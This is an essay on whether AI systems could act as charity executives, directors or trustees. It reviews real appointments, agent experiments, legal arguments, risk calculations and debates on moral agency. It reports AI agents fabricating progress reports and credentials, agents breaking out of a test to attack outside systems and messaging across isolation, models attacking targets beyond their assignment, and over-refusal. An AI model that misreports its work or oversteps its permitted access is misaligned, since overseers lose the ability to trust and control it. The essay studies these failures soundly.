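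### Two other announced appointments

In 2024, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company made a more modest appointment, creating the post of AI observer on its board for Aiden Insight, a product of the local technology firm G42. Aiden follows the discussion as it happens, picks out themes, and offers data and suggestions. Board observers attend meetings but cannot vote, so the system gained no legal power and the rule about individual directors did not apply. The company still appears to get most of the benefits that the Kazakh fund gets from SKAI.

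Albania went further in name in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister who would take over public procurement and rid it of corruption. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister, so he kept whatever authority a minister has over tenders.

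That leaves open how much influence Diella could acquire in practice. If procurement officers routinely accepted an AI system's ranking of bids, the system would largely determine who won contracts, whether or not it had the title of minister. The title can overstate or understate a system's influence, and cases in which AI agents have actually done the work are more useful for charities.

### Agents that raise money

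In the AI Village, an experiment run by AI Digest, several AI agents are given a shared goal and anyone can watch them pursue it. In the spring of 2025 the goal was to raise money for charity. Four agents worked for two hours a day over about a month and raised $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. That comes to $8.27 for each hour an agent worked, before the cost of running the models.

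The initial line-up was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Claude, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. As developers released better models, the line-up changed. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part for the whole month. The agents set up a donation page on JustGiving and ran an active Twitter account, but they also duplicated one another's work and spent hours on documents and progress trackers that nobody needed.

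Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a typical mistake when it tried to thank donors by email. The idea was sensible, because thanked donors are more likely to give again, but Claude wrote the message without having an address to send it to, then made one up. When the message failed, a person had to explain that the address did not exist and that troubleshooting would not help.

People helped and hindered the agents throughout. Human moderators steered them away from dead ends and sometimes had to urge them to stop writing reports. Members of the public could talk to the agents and easily distracted them, once by getting them to investigate a supposed link between the video games company EA Sports and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Reddit suspended one agent's account. It is hard to know why the donors gave. Some may have found the appeal persuasive,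 but others may have been amused by the experiment or felt sorry for the agents, so $1,984 probably overstates what the agents could raise on their merits.

All these models are now several generations old. In 2026 a newer group, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, marked the project's first anniversary with a campaign for Doctors Without Borders. An appeal under the name of Claude Sonnet 4.6 said the agents had chosen the cause together. It called the charity one of the most effective in global health "according to EA-aligned analysis", meaning research from the effective altruism movement, but cited none. Because the appeal was written at the start of the campaign, it shows what the newer agents attempted but not how much they raised.

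In 2026 the agents chose the beneficiary, which is a real use of discretion, but the money came from donors who could refuse to give. The gifts went through established donation platforms to established charities, whose human boards decided how to spend them. No agent had to choose between two clinics or close a programme.

### Nonprofits that say agents run their operations

A few small nonprofits describe something closer to an organisation run by AI agents. They publish only their own accounts, and neither of the two below offers audited results.

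E5 Enclave works in Liberty City, a neighbourhood of Miami. Its president, Israel Lee Armstead, describes its use of AI agents in *The Agentic Nonprofit* (Armstead, 2026). He calls the agents a "permanent board", though they are not legally directors and do work that a back office would normally do. An agent named Scout searches grant databases every morning, scores new opportunities for fit and files the promising ones. Another, Percy, drafts the applications. A third checks that letters and articles match the organisation's voice, and others verify statistics. Armstead credits the agents with producing a dataset on 50 cities in three weeks and helping E5 file more grant applications in three months than in its first year. He does not report how many of those applications succeeded.

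A person must authorise every financial commitment, and Armstead writes that the agents make no decisions about programmes, community relationships or resource allocation.

The line is less clear for documents. The chairman reviews those "above a defined quality threshold". The stated minimum for everything that leaves the organisation is a review by three agents, which build the document, review it and check its voice. On that description, some letters may go out without any person having read them, which would be authority to act within limits, the third degree of transfer. Scout also has influence that the rule about money does not cover. E5 cannot apply for a grant that Scout has scored too low for anyone to notice, and over time the grants E5 wins will affect which programmes it can afford.

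The rules are tighter at Frynds, which calls itself a nonprofit run by AI agents and has one human founder, Finn. According to Frynds' *How It Works*, an agent called Perry manages the others and assigns tasks to specialists in research, planning and marketing, which send their results back to Perry. No agent may publish, send or commit to anything outside the organisation until Finn approves it, so this is the second degree, drafting for approval. Finn can also read every message the agents exchange.

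Oversight then depends on one person's attention. Finn can easily veto a blog post, because it is short and he can judge it by reading it. Vetoing a financial model or a summary of 300 research papers would be harder, because he would have to redo much of the work to find a mistake. Neither organisation reports how often its human reviewers send work back, so outsiders can't tell whether those reviewers are careful or approve everything.

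Both organisations advertise how much their agents do, but neither claims to have given them executive authority over money. Both present the human veto as a selling point, perhaps out of prudence or perhaps because donors want to hear it.

### Businesses that agents have run

Businesses make better test cases than charities because profit is a quick and fairly reliable measure of success. The best-known experiment is Project Vend, in which the AI developer Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work at its request.

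Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the first version of the shop for about a month in the spring of 2025, and the shop's worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had switched to newer models, given them better tools for tracking costs, and added a second agent as a kind of chief executive. The shop then mostly turned a profit. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving stock away, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

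These results come from old models, and the improvement within a single year is at least as informative as the early losses. The newsroom's trick is still relevant, because an agent that hands out a charity's money will meet people with stronger reasons to mislead it than the journalists had.

*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a test of AI agents running a whole company rather than a shop. The journalist Evan Ratliff set it up with himself and an AI agent, Kyle, as joint chief executives. Other agents headed sales, technology and human resources. Ratliff gave the agents email addresses, phone numbers and Slack accounts, and set them to build an app. He also hired a human intern, Julia, and had an agent supervise her.

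In three months the agents built a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app that wastes time on the internet on its user's behalf. Some people used it, but by May 2026 the company had made no money and Kyle's pitches to investors had failed.

The AI agents managed Julia erratically. They often forgot tasks they had given her, although Frynds lists remembering instructions among the strengths of AI agents. One agent sent her 11 messages in a minute to ask how work was going. Another fired her by voicemail and then kept messaging her as if she still worked there.

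Ratliff estimated that about a tenth of what the agents told him was made up. The head of technology reported a 40% improvement in the app's performance on phones, although nobody had done any development. Kyle claimed a Stanford degree and an investment of more than a million dollars. Once an agent had made something up, the claim went into its stored memory and the agent then repeated it as fact. A board that relied on these reports to oversee the agents would have had a partly false picture of the company.

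Ratliff also had trouble controlling how much the agents did. When he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates and used up $30 of computing credit before he stopped them. At other times they did nothing until he prompted them. He found that being the only human executive gave him more work because he had to check whether each piece of work was real.

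HurumoAI had some successes that a charity might care about. The agents did useful work when Ratliff gave them a tight structure, and managing them involved no emotional strain. Julia felt less judged by them than she would have by human colleagues and shared ideas more freely. But this was one company, set up partly to make an entertaining podcast, with no comparison group of human founders. Many human start-ups also make no money in their first year. The fabricated reports are stronger evidence against the agents than the missing revenue, because even a competent human manager would soon be fired for inventing a tenth of his reports.

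### Longer tasks and unrequested actions

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments began. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current tests contain too few tasks that long.

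By definition, a model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and its horizon at an 80% success rate is shorter. The figure therefore does not show that it could safely run a hardship fund for two working days. The tests also consist mostly of software work with a clear criterion of success. There is no such criterion for whether a grant was a good use of money, and the answer may take years to emerge. The measurements do show that the blunders of 2025 are a bad guide to what agents can now do with well-defined work.

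A more capable agent can also do more things nobody asked it to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute later tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The testers had switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards, and the assignment itself involved hacking, so neither percentage can be applied to an agent that reads grant applications.

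Still, the incidents bear on how a board should set limits. A chief executive authorised to make payments of up to £500 understands that she must not split one £2,000 payment into four. An AI agent may try to get around the same limit to reach its goal. A board that wants the limit to hold would do better to have the bank refuse a second payment to the same family than to rely on the agent to follow the written policy.

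## What speaks for letting AI systems hold executive authority?

Advocates of AI executives argue that a system without a human executive's friendships, career and time limits could serve an organisation better, and that legislators should change any law that prevents this. Most of these advocates write about companies or private trusts, but several of their arguments are at least as strong for charities.

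### Independence

A board should keep a check on managers, but managers often help choose the board. *The Independence Illusion* (Resnick, 2026) gives the example of Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company. Its board approved the purchase of Tidal, a music-streaming service in financial distress, from Dorsey's friend Jay-Z for $300 million. A court called the deal "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' claim because friendship alone does not disqualify a director under Delaware law.

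Zhaoyi Li, in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, proposes appointing AI systems as independent directors. She argues that term limits, external audits and fuller disclosure have failed to make human directors truly independent, whereas an AI director would have no salary, relatives or career to favour. It would serve alongside human directors and owe similar duties of care and loyalty. Li wants Delaware to amend its law, which currently requires directors to be natural persons. She concedes that AI directors would lack social capital and struggle with complex ethical dilemmas, and that one might become a "super director" that dominates the board's discussions.

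Charities need independent judgement at least as much as companies do, because many charity boards choose their own successors and no shareholder can sue them. At the imaginary hardship charity, a trustee might know some of the applicants, and her colleagues might hesitate to question a grant to her cousin.

The best-known reply is Enriques and Zetzsche's *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020). The fallacy is to compare supposedly perfect machines with fallible humans. They accept that an AI system need only do better than a human board, but they deny that it would be neutral, because software reflects the interests of whoever selects and controls it, and suppliers have an incentive to please the managers who buy it. If executives commission a system to set their own pay, for example, it will find the package that suits them best within existing practice. Directors may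 also find it harder to challenge a figure from a machine that looks objective than one from a colleague who obviously stands to gain.

If a charity's chief executive picks the AI director, writes its instructions and chooses which papers it sees, the chief executive in effect gains a second vote. Kazakhstan's national fund has much the same problem with its AI director, SKAI, which the fund's own staff maintain.

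The AI system's developer has interests too. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that commercial AI assistants can have a conflict of loyalty when their developers optimise them for engagement, retention or user satisfaction. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), research on aligning AI systems with human values has not addressed conflicts between a user's aims and the interests of the company deploying the system. An AI chief executive would have to decide whether the charity should renew its contract with the AI developer. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that a duty of loyalty should forbid kickback arrangements, but training could bias the system towards the developer's products without one.

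Resnick replies that people can test software for bias and correct it: "We can patch an algorithm. We cannot patch a friendship." This is a real advantage, because a charity could give an AI system the same application under 50 different surnames and see whether the answer changed. It could not test a trustee this way. However, such tests find only the biases that somebody thought to look for, and somebody independent of the managers and the developer has to run them. The charity would therefore still need a few trustworthy people, though perhaps fewer than before.

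Enriques and Zetzsche concede that machines might solve the core problems of corporate governance if humans gave up all control of companies. In *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), a short version of their article, they add that by then people "will have more pressing issues to worry about".

### Cost and consistency

For a small charity, the alternative to an AI trustee may be an empty chair. Anselmo Reyes's chapter *Trust Law and AI* (2024) argues that AI should be able to act as an acceptable trustee of an express trust, meaning one that somebody has set up deliberately. He rejects the view that trusts which leave a lot to the trustee's discretion are unsuitable. As Brown summarises the proposal, AI trustees would be cheaper and more consistent than human ones. Human "protectors" would assist them, and contracts would provide remedies for programming errors.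 (In trust law, a protector is someone other than the trustee who has powers over the trust, such as a veto or the right to replace the trustee.)

Romanova (2025) similarly argues in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* that autonomous AI managers could help companies and regions that are short of skilled people. An animal shelter with two overworked trustees and no treasurer has the same problem. Even a mediocre AI treasurer might be an improvement if it detected that the shelter was about to run out of cash.

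Brown objects that AI lacks legal personality, which a legislature could remedy, and that protectors and contracts would not relieve trustees of their accountability. He also thinks that trusteeship involves judgements AI cannot make, and cites *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987). One beneficiary of an estate was entitled to 46/80 of the shares in a hotel company and asked the trustees to transfer them to him. The arithmetic was simple, but he would have received more than 46/80 of the value, because a majority stake is worth more per share than a minority one. In fairness to the other beneficiaries, the court had the shares sold on the open market instead.

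AI now seems able to handle this example. The extra value of a controlling stake is a textbook topic, and a current AI system given the will and the accounts to read could well point it out.

Protectors are a bigger difficulty for Reyes. To notice bad decisions, a protector must know nearly as much about the charity as a trustee does, so a charity that cannot find trustees will probably struggle to find protectors too. Having one professional act as protector for 100 small charities would keep the cost down, but that person would have little time for each. The charity might do better to merge with a neighbour or share its treasurer.

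If an AI system treats all families with the same income alike, the result no longer depends on which trustees came to the meeting. The drawback of this consistency is that if the system misreads the accounts of self-employed applicants, it will misread all of them, whereas one of several human readers might have caught the mistake.

### Fidelity to the founder

Someone who leaves a permanent gift to charity has to trust future board members she will never meet, who may lose interest in her cause or prefer a more fashionable one. AI offers such donors a new kind of control over those later decisions. *Once Removed* (2025), an episode in a series on legacy planning by the American law firm McGuireWoods, describes a "settlor-trained AI" trustee, which would learn a donor's wishes and decide as the donor would have done. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* describes a hypothetical system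 that learns from a business founder's emails, speeches and philanthropic decisions, so that the founder's influence continues after death.

Donors often cannot serve as trustees of their own trusts without losing tax or asset-protection benefits, and a system built to replicate the donor's decisions exactly might be treated as the donor. McGuireWoods lists estate tax, asset protection and fiduciary duty among the open legal issues.

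The more basic objection is that purposes need reinterpretation. Suppose a founder in 1950 left money to supply iron lungs to children with polio. A trustee who followed her instructions exactly would have almost nobody to help today. Enriques and Zetzsche point out that governance arrangements are deliberately incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation, and that a board's task is to fill the gaps as they appear. They also doubt that patterns in past data can settle questions about a changed world.

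Defenders of the AI trustee could answer that it would also reinterpret the founder's wishes. A system that had read her letters might conclude that she cared about breathing, disabled children, or diseases that frightened parents, and could suggest ventilators, wheelchairs or vaccines accordingly. But the founder is dead and cannot say which of these she meant. Two developers working from the same letters might build systems that interpret her differently, and whoever ran the charity would have to choose between them. Developers also retire their models after a few years, so a trust that lasted a century would go through many models, each of which might interpret her differently.

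The founder's opinions are also distinct from the charity's purpose. She may have wanted to cure polio and also disliked the doctors at a particular hospital, but trustees have no duty to act on that dislike. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that trust law traditionally required identifiable beneficiaries so that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. A simulated founder would strengthen a dead founder's influence without giving any living person a better way to check it. It might still be a useful adviser that the board must consult but can overrule.

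### Can a developer specify loyalty?

Independence and fidelity are worth having only if the system pursues the charity's purpose. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes a six-step method for designing or auditing AI systems that uphold the fiduciary duties of the people or companies that operate them. A designer could apply the steps to the hardship charity as follows.

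1. **Context.** Establish the setting, its purpose and its rules, in this case the relief of poverty under charity law.
2. **Identification.** Decide whose interests count. Families who apply obviously do, but families who might apply next year may too.
3. **Assessment.** Work out what is good for them, and how to measure it.
4. **Aggregation.** Decide what to do when their interests conflict, for instance whether to give £2,000 to one family or £500 to each of four.
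5. **Loyalty.** Make the system pursue the resulting objective and nothing that conflicts with it.
6. **Care.** Test for foreseeable harms as thoroughly as a prudent person in that field would.

The third and fourth steps are the hardest for a charity. A designer can't infer people's interests from their behaviour alone, because people often act against their own interests. The designer also can't expect a perfect formula for combining those interests, because theorems about voting show that no method satisfies every condition one would reasonably want.

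Mistakes at these steps can do serious harm. Benthall and Shekman cite a mathematical result that an AI system with an incomplete objective can cause arbitrarily large harm, because it will sacrifice anything the objective leaves out to maximise what it includes. If the hardship charity's objective included the number of families paid and the speed of payment but not how desperate they were, the system would favour applicants with tidy paperwork and leave homeless families waiting. A more capable system would make this problem worse. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a system could detect when its objective does not cover a decision and ask for more information. They regard an AI corporate director as particularly risky because it would combine sweeping power with a narrow objective.

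Some parts of loyalty are easier to specify. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define loyalty as protecting the private information of the person the agent represents and resisting manipulation by others. A charity selling a disused hall would want both from its negotiator. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget during a rental negotiation and changed its financial advice in response to made-up endorsements. They then trained smaller models against another AI model that tried to reconstruct the private facts from each reply. The reward was a score for useful work minus half the score for leaked information. This training reduced leakage in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points.

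*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations where they represented one party in dealings with another. Nine failed the party they represented in at most about a fifth of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused that party's reasonable requests. Better instructions and extra training helped, but versions that leaked less information tended to refuse more requests, and none did well on both.

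In both studies, somebody tells the agent what to protect and what to achieve. A charity could write such a brief for selling a hall, but not for relieving poverty, because much of an executive's job is to work out what that purpose requires. Developers can therefore specify much more of what a loyal negotiator does than of what a loyal chief executive does.

### What beneficiaries would lose

Requiring charities to have human executives may mean that they help fewer people. Suppose an AI executive could get $500,000 more value each year from the same budget. At $500 a grant, that is equivalent to helping another 1,000 families. If the law requires a human executive, those families go without that help, and they will probably never find out. Trustees may not spend a charity's money on their own comfort, so it is fair to ask why families should lose help because other people prefer human decision-makers.

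Li draws on a related argument by the law professor Eugene Volokh, who holds that society needs compassionate judgement but doesn't need the judges themselves to be compassionate. A family behind with the rent may care much more about whether the grant arrives than about whether a person or an AI system approved it.

The case for AI executives depends on how they compare with humans who use the same technology, which is the comparison Enriques and Zetzsche make between algorithmic and human boards. If trustees could read the system's recommendations and approve them within a week, they would keep most of the extra value without giving up their authority. Only the value that would be lost by requiring human approval therefore counts in favour of giving the system authority.

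That amount could be large after a flood, when families need cash within hours, or in a programme with more applications than any staff could read. Such cases support letting a system make many small payments within limits, but they are a much weaker argument for making it chief executive, since a decision to close a programme can usually wait a week. Evidence from AI agents at work does not yet show that they run charities better than people do. If good evidence of that did appear, defenders of human authority would have to explain to the 1,000 families why something else mattered more.

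### How much risk would the gain justify?

A hypothetical charity spends $10 million a year. An AI executive would raise the value of its work by 5%, or $0.5 million, compared with human executives who use the same system as an adviser. A grave error, such as paying most of the year's grants to fraudsters, would cost $8 million. If the chance of such an error in any year is *p*, the expected net gain in millions of dollars is 0.5 − 8*p*.

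The charity breaks even when *p* is 0.5 ÷ 8, or 6.25%, which is one grave error every 16 years on average. If *p* is 2%, the charity gains an average of $340,000 a year, and if *p* is 10%, it loses an average of $300,000. Human executives make grave errors too, so *p* should be only the extra risk from using an AI executive. If people would make such an error in 1% of years, the charity would still break even with an AI executive that made one in 7.25% of years.

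Limits on the system's powers can matter more than its reliability. If the bank's controls capped the loss from any error at $1 million without reducing the gain, the break-even chance of error would rise to 50%.

Suppose that 200 such charities use AI executives, each with a 2% chance of a grave error per year. The expected loss per charity is the same whether their errors are independent or they all rely on one model and always fail together. But independent errors would affect about four charities in an average year, while a shared model would have a 2% chance each year of causing all 200 to fail at once.

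| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per charity per year | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Charities that fail in a typical year | About 4 | None |
| Charities that fail in a one-in-100 bad year | 9 | 200 |
| Total loss in that bad year | $72 million | $1.6 billion |
| Chance of ten years with no failures | Practically zero | 82% |

If four charities fail, others can take on their beneficiaries and donors can make up some of the loss, but there may be nobody left to help if 200 fail in the same week. The shared model would also probably look safe for a decade, which would encourage more charities to adopt it.

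Real cases would fall between the two columns, but there is good reason to expect a strong correlation. A fraudster who found a form of words that made one system pay could use it on all 200. A faulty update could reach them all overnight. Li and Shi found that over-refusal depended on the particular release, not the developer, so charities could reduce this risk somewhat by using different releases. That might not be enough, because different products can share training data. Enriques and Zetzsche note that developers trained many compliance tools on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, although its internal communications were far from typical.

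Human-run charities can fail together as well. Several American foundations closed after Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in 2008 because they had all invested with him. But their boards had decided separately to invest, and many others had declined.

The calculation leaves a lot out. An $8 million loss might close a $10 million charity for good, and all its future work would then be lost too. A dollar figure also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A slightly better grants programme, for example, does not compensate a child whom the charity placed with an abusive carer. The calculation also omits who would have to make good the loss, and any claim beneficiaries might have to a human decision-maker regardless of the results.

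It also treats *p* as known. To be 95% confident that the annual chance of a grave error was below 6.25%, a regulator would need about 47 years without such an error at one charity, or one year without one at 47 charities whose risks were independent. With 200 charities, this would take about three months. But if they all used the same model and could only fail together, the regulator would learn little more from an error-free year at all 200 than from an error-free year at one.

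## Must a steward of public trust be sentient?

Some people who want humans in charge of charities would not change their minds if AI systems ran charities better. They think that looking after resources for the public takes a capacity that only a being with feelings can have. Their claim can take the form of an argument:

1. A steward of public trust must have a certain capacity.
2. Only sentient beings have that capacity.
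3. AI systems are not sentient.
4. Therefore AI systems cannot be stewards of public trust.

The conclusion follows as long as "that capacity" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2, so a defender of the argument has to name one capacity that makes both premises true. This is difficult. Nearly everyone would agree that a trustee must understand her duties, but it is unclear whether such understanding requires feelings. Guilt certainly does, but whether a trustee must be able to feel guilty is also unclear. The main proposals for the capacity are conscience, moral understanding, fitness to be trusted and a first-person point of view.

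The argument is about what ought to be permitted, so if it is sound, a legislature would be wrong to give AI systems the legal personhood they need to hold office. If choosing which families deserve a grant requires the missing capacity, trustees also should not leave that choice to an AI system, even if they stay in office themselves.

### Conscience

English trust law grew out of the Court of Chancery, which enforced trusts because a legal owner could not in good conscience keep for himself what he had agreed to hold for someone else. Samet (2024), in *On Trusts, Hypocrisy and Conscience*, argues that conscience is still central to trust law, so that anyone who sues a trustee is demanding that he do what conscience requires. Brown cites her to support his view that no AI system, however advanced, could be a trustee.

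One of Brown's illustrations is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the lease for himself, and the court made him account for the profits. The Lord Chancellor admitted that it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person who could not have the lease. Brown thinks such rules have a moral dimension that attaches to the trustee's conscience.

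The case also suggests the opposite conclusion, because the court did not need to know what the trustee felt. The child could not have had the lease anyway, and the trustee may have felt entirely innocent. In *Boardman v Phipps*, which Brown also cites, two people acted in good faith and made money for a trust as well as for themselves, yet still had to give up their profits. Conscience in these cases is a standard that judges apply from outside, so an AI system could keep to it without feeling shame.

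Courts care what a trustee knew. In *Westdeutsche v Islington* (1996), Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that people cannot be trustees while they are ignorant of the facts alleged to affect their conscience. But knowing a fact is different from feeling something about it. Philosophers call a state *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning, memory and action, and *phenomenally conscious* if it is felt. The legal test seems to require only access consciousness.

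Conscience does more outside court, where a twinge of guilt may stop a trustee from hiring her cousin long before a regulator hears of the plan. This is valuable because so few people watch what charities do. It is a good reason to want stewards with a dependable motive to act well, but Brown would need a further argument to show that only feelings can provide that motive.

### Moral understanding

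Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that neither algorithms nor moral zombies can be moral agents. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a moral person does, giving to charity and protecting the weak, but feels no pain, sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble these creatures in the tasks they take over from people.

Véliz starts from the idea that moral agents act for moral reasons. A consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to them, and in her view nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. A person would see her aching arms as a reason to help, but to the robot they are part of an instruction, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Its "values" are items on a list, perhaps with a number attached to each. According to Véliz, a helper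 need not have felt the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is.

At the hardship charity, a trustee who has been cold and frightened knows what an unheated flat means to a family, while the AI system has a field marked "no heating" and a numerical weight for it. Véliz expects this difference to show in cases nobody foresaw, because a system without moral understanding can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, a programmer might tell it never to make people cry, but that rule would stop a child from getting a needed vaccination. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but other cases would turn up.

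That part of her argument is a prediction about behaviour, and it has aged badly. Nobody writes a list of exceptions for a current language model, which can work out for itself that a nurse should vaccinate a crying child. Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. Language models often do revise a recommendation when a user points out something they have missed. (They can also revise it for bad reasons, as when made-up endorsements changed GPT-5.5's financial advice.)

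Her central claim is that a being without feelings would not understand what it was doing, however well it behaved. This claim does not depend on the prediction, because a moral zombie would by definition behave in all these ways too.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, denies that a moral agent must be conscious. She goes through the capacities a moral agent needs and asks whether each requires experience.

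- **Moral concepts.** A being that had never felt pain would lack one part of the concept. It could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.
- **Responding to reasons.** If an agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and therefore helps, it has acted for a moral reason. Beliefs and desires need not involve any feeling. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without experiencing a pang of longing.
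- **Moral understanding.** Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving the explanation in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of them obviously requires experience.

Semler adds that feelings often mislead people. A trustee who was once evicted may understand homelessness better than her colleagues, but may also give too much to families facing eviction and too little to families who cannot afford food. Semler claims only that lacking consciousness would not prevent an AI system from being a moral agent, not that any existing system is one.

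Véliz and Semler also disagree about psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but feel no remorse. Véliz concludes that intelligence does not produce moral agency, and doubts that psychopaths are full moral agents. Semler suggests they may be bad moral agents. In practice, charity law is closer to Semler's view, because it bars people with certain convictions for dishonesty from being trustees but does not require candidates to be tested for empathy.

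Semler's case is convincing on knowledge, since someone who had never been hungry could learn enough about hunger to run a food bank. Her case is weaker on motivation, because her imagined agent acts morally only if it wants to do what is right, and Véliz would deny that a state which merely steers behaviour is a real desire. Even if Véliz is right, anyone who argues that a steward must be sentient still has to show that a steward needs a real desire for good outcomes, and that a stable disposition to pursue them would not be enough.

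### Trust and reliance

The phrase "public trust" suggests another candidate. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's daily walk was so punctual that his neighbours could tell the time by it. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but not betrayed. To trust someone, in Baier's account, is to depend on their good will, usually by letting them look after something one values and giving them some discretion over how.

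This describes charitable giving well. A donor will be annoyed if faulty software makes her payment fail, but she will feel betrayed if the treasurer steals the money. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them, because the systems have no emotions and nobody can hold them responsible. If a steward must be fit to be trusted, and trust is directed at good will, premises 1 and 2 both look plausible.

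Other accounts of trust do not lead to that conclusion. C. Thi Nguyen thinks that to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber trusts a rope. On his account people can trust an AI system, but this does little for advocates of AI trustees, because people can also trust things that are unable to manage an endowment, such as ropes. Katherine Hawley's account is more useful. She holds that trusting someone to do something means taking them to have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. This fits trust law. *Re-imagining the Express Trust*, a 2024 University of Cambridge lecture on the subject, presents a theory of the trust as a way of making a "stewardship commitment".

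A bank can make a commitment of that kind, and a court can enforce it. An AI system currently cannot make an enforceable commitment, because it has no legal personhood and no assets of its own. On Hawley's account, then, AI systems are unfit to be trustees for reasons that are unrelated to sentience and that a legislature might be able to remove.

The people a charity serves also may not depend much on anyone's good will. A family with nowhere else to turn may apply to the hardship charity without trusting it at all. Kind trustees would help the family, but so would enforceable duties. In *Restoring trust in the trust*, Bryan (2026) finds two limits on the amorality of trusts that people treat as mere contracts: a core of fiduciary obligations that nobody can exclude, and the trustee's accountability to the court as well as to the beneficiaries. Both would constrain even a trustee with no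 good will.

### A first-person point of view

Brown also draws on the management scholars Teppo Felin and Mari Sako and the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who think some decisions need the point of view of the particular actor making them. In *AI and Actor-Specific Decisions*, Felin says such decisions are forward-looking, are particular to one actor, take a lot of reasoning, and require experiments that produce new data. He proposes these four features, abbreviated to FIRE, as a test of which decisions to keep away from AI.

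Suppose the hardship charity is considering opening a debt advice service in a town where nobody has tried one. Records from other charities will be of limited help. The trustees need a theory of why families in this town fall into debt, and they may have to test it with a small pilot. Felin argues that AI cannot take this approach because it works from a third-person view of whole populations.

This is a fair warning about systems that predict from past cases, and it would apply to software that suggested debt advice because it was popular elsewhere. It applies less clearly to AI agents. An agent that had read the charity's own files, proposed a pilot with 30 families and revised its plan after seeing the results would have information about that particular charity. Whether it reasoned well from that information would depend on its ability. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) separates the strategic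 tasks that AI can perform from the discretion that organisations give it, and argues that adoption will also depend on whether anyone can verify the work. By that standard, a capable system might still be a poor choice to lead a charity, because the effects of a debt advice service take years to appear.

Even if Felin is right, the point of view he describes is not the same as sentience. An actor in his sense has its own situation, plans and theory of what will work, as do businesses and charities. A trustee must set aside much of her personal outlook because she has to decide for the charity's purposes, not her own. The point of view that matters here is therefore the charity's, and a charity has no feelings.

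### Agency without experience

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that moral agency does not require a mind, a view they call "mind-less morality". They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting and can adapt its rules, and as a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. According to Véliz, they consider an agent *accountable* for whatever it is the source of, but *responsible* only if it also has the right intentions.

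Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already involves treating it as open to praise and blame. The definition she criticises is useful for finding out which system caused a harm, but it would be a poor test for trustees. Software that sent grants to the wrong families would be "accountable" in this sense, but the families who missed out could not get an explanation, an apology or their money from it.

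In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. He thinks that companies, courts and states meet these conditions in their own right. He argues that social scientists cannot explain what a firm does without treating it as an agent, and that if an explanation cannot do without some property, this is a provisional reason to believe the property is real. AI systems can meet the same conditions, so he regards corporations and AI systems as similar kinds of non-human agent.

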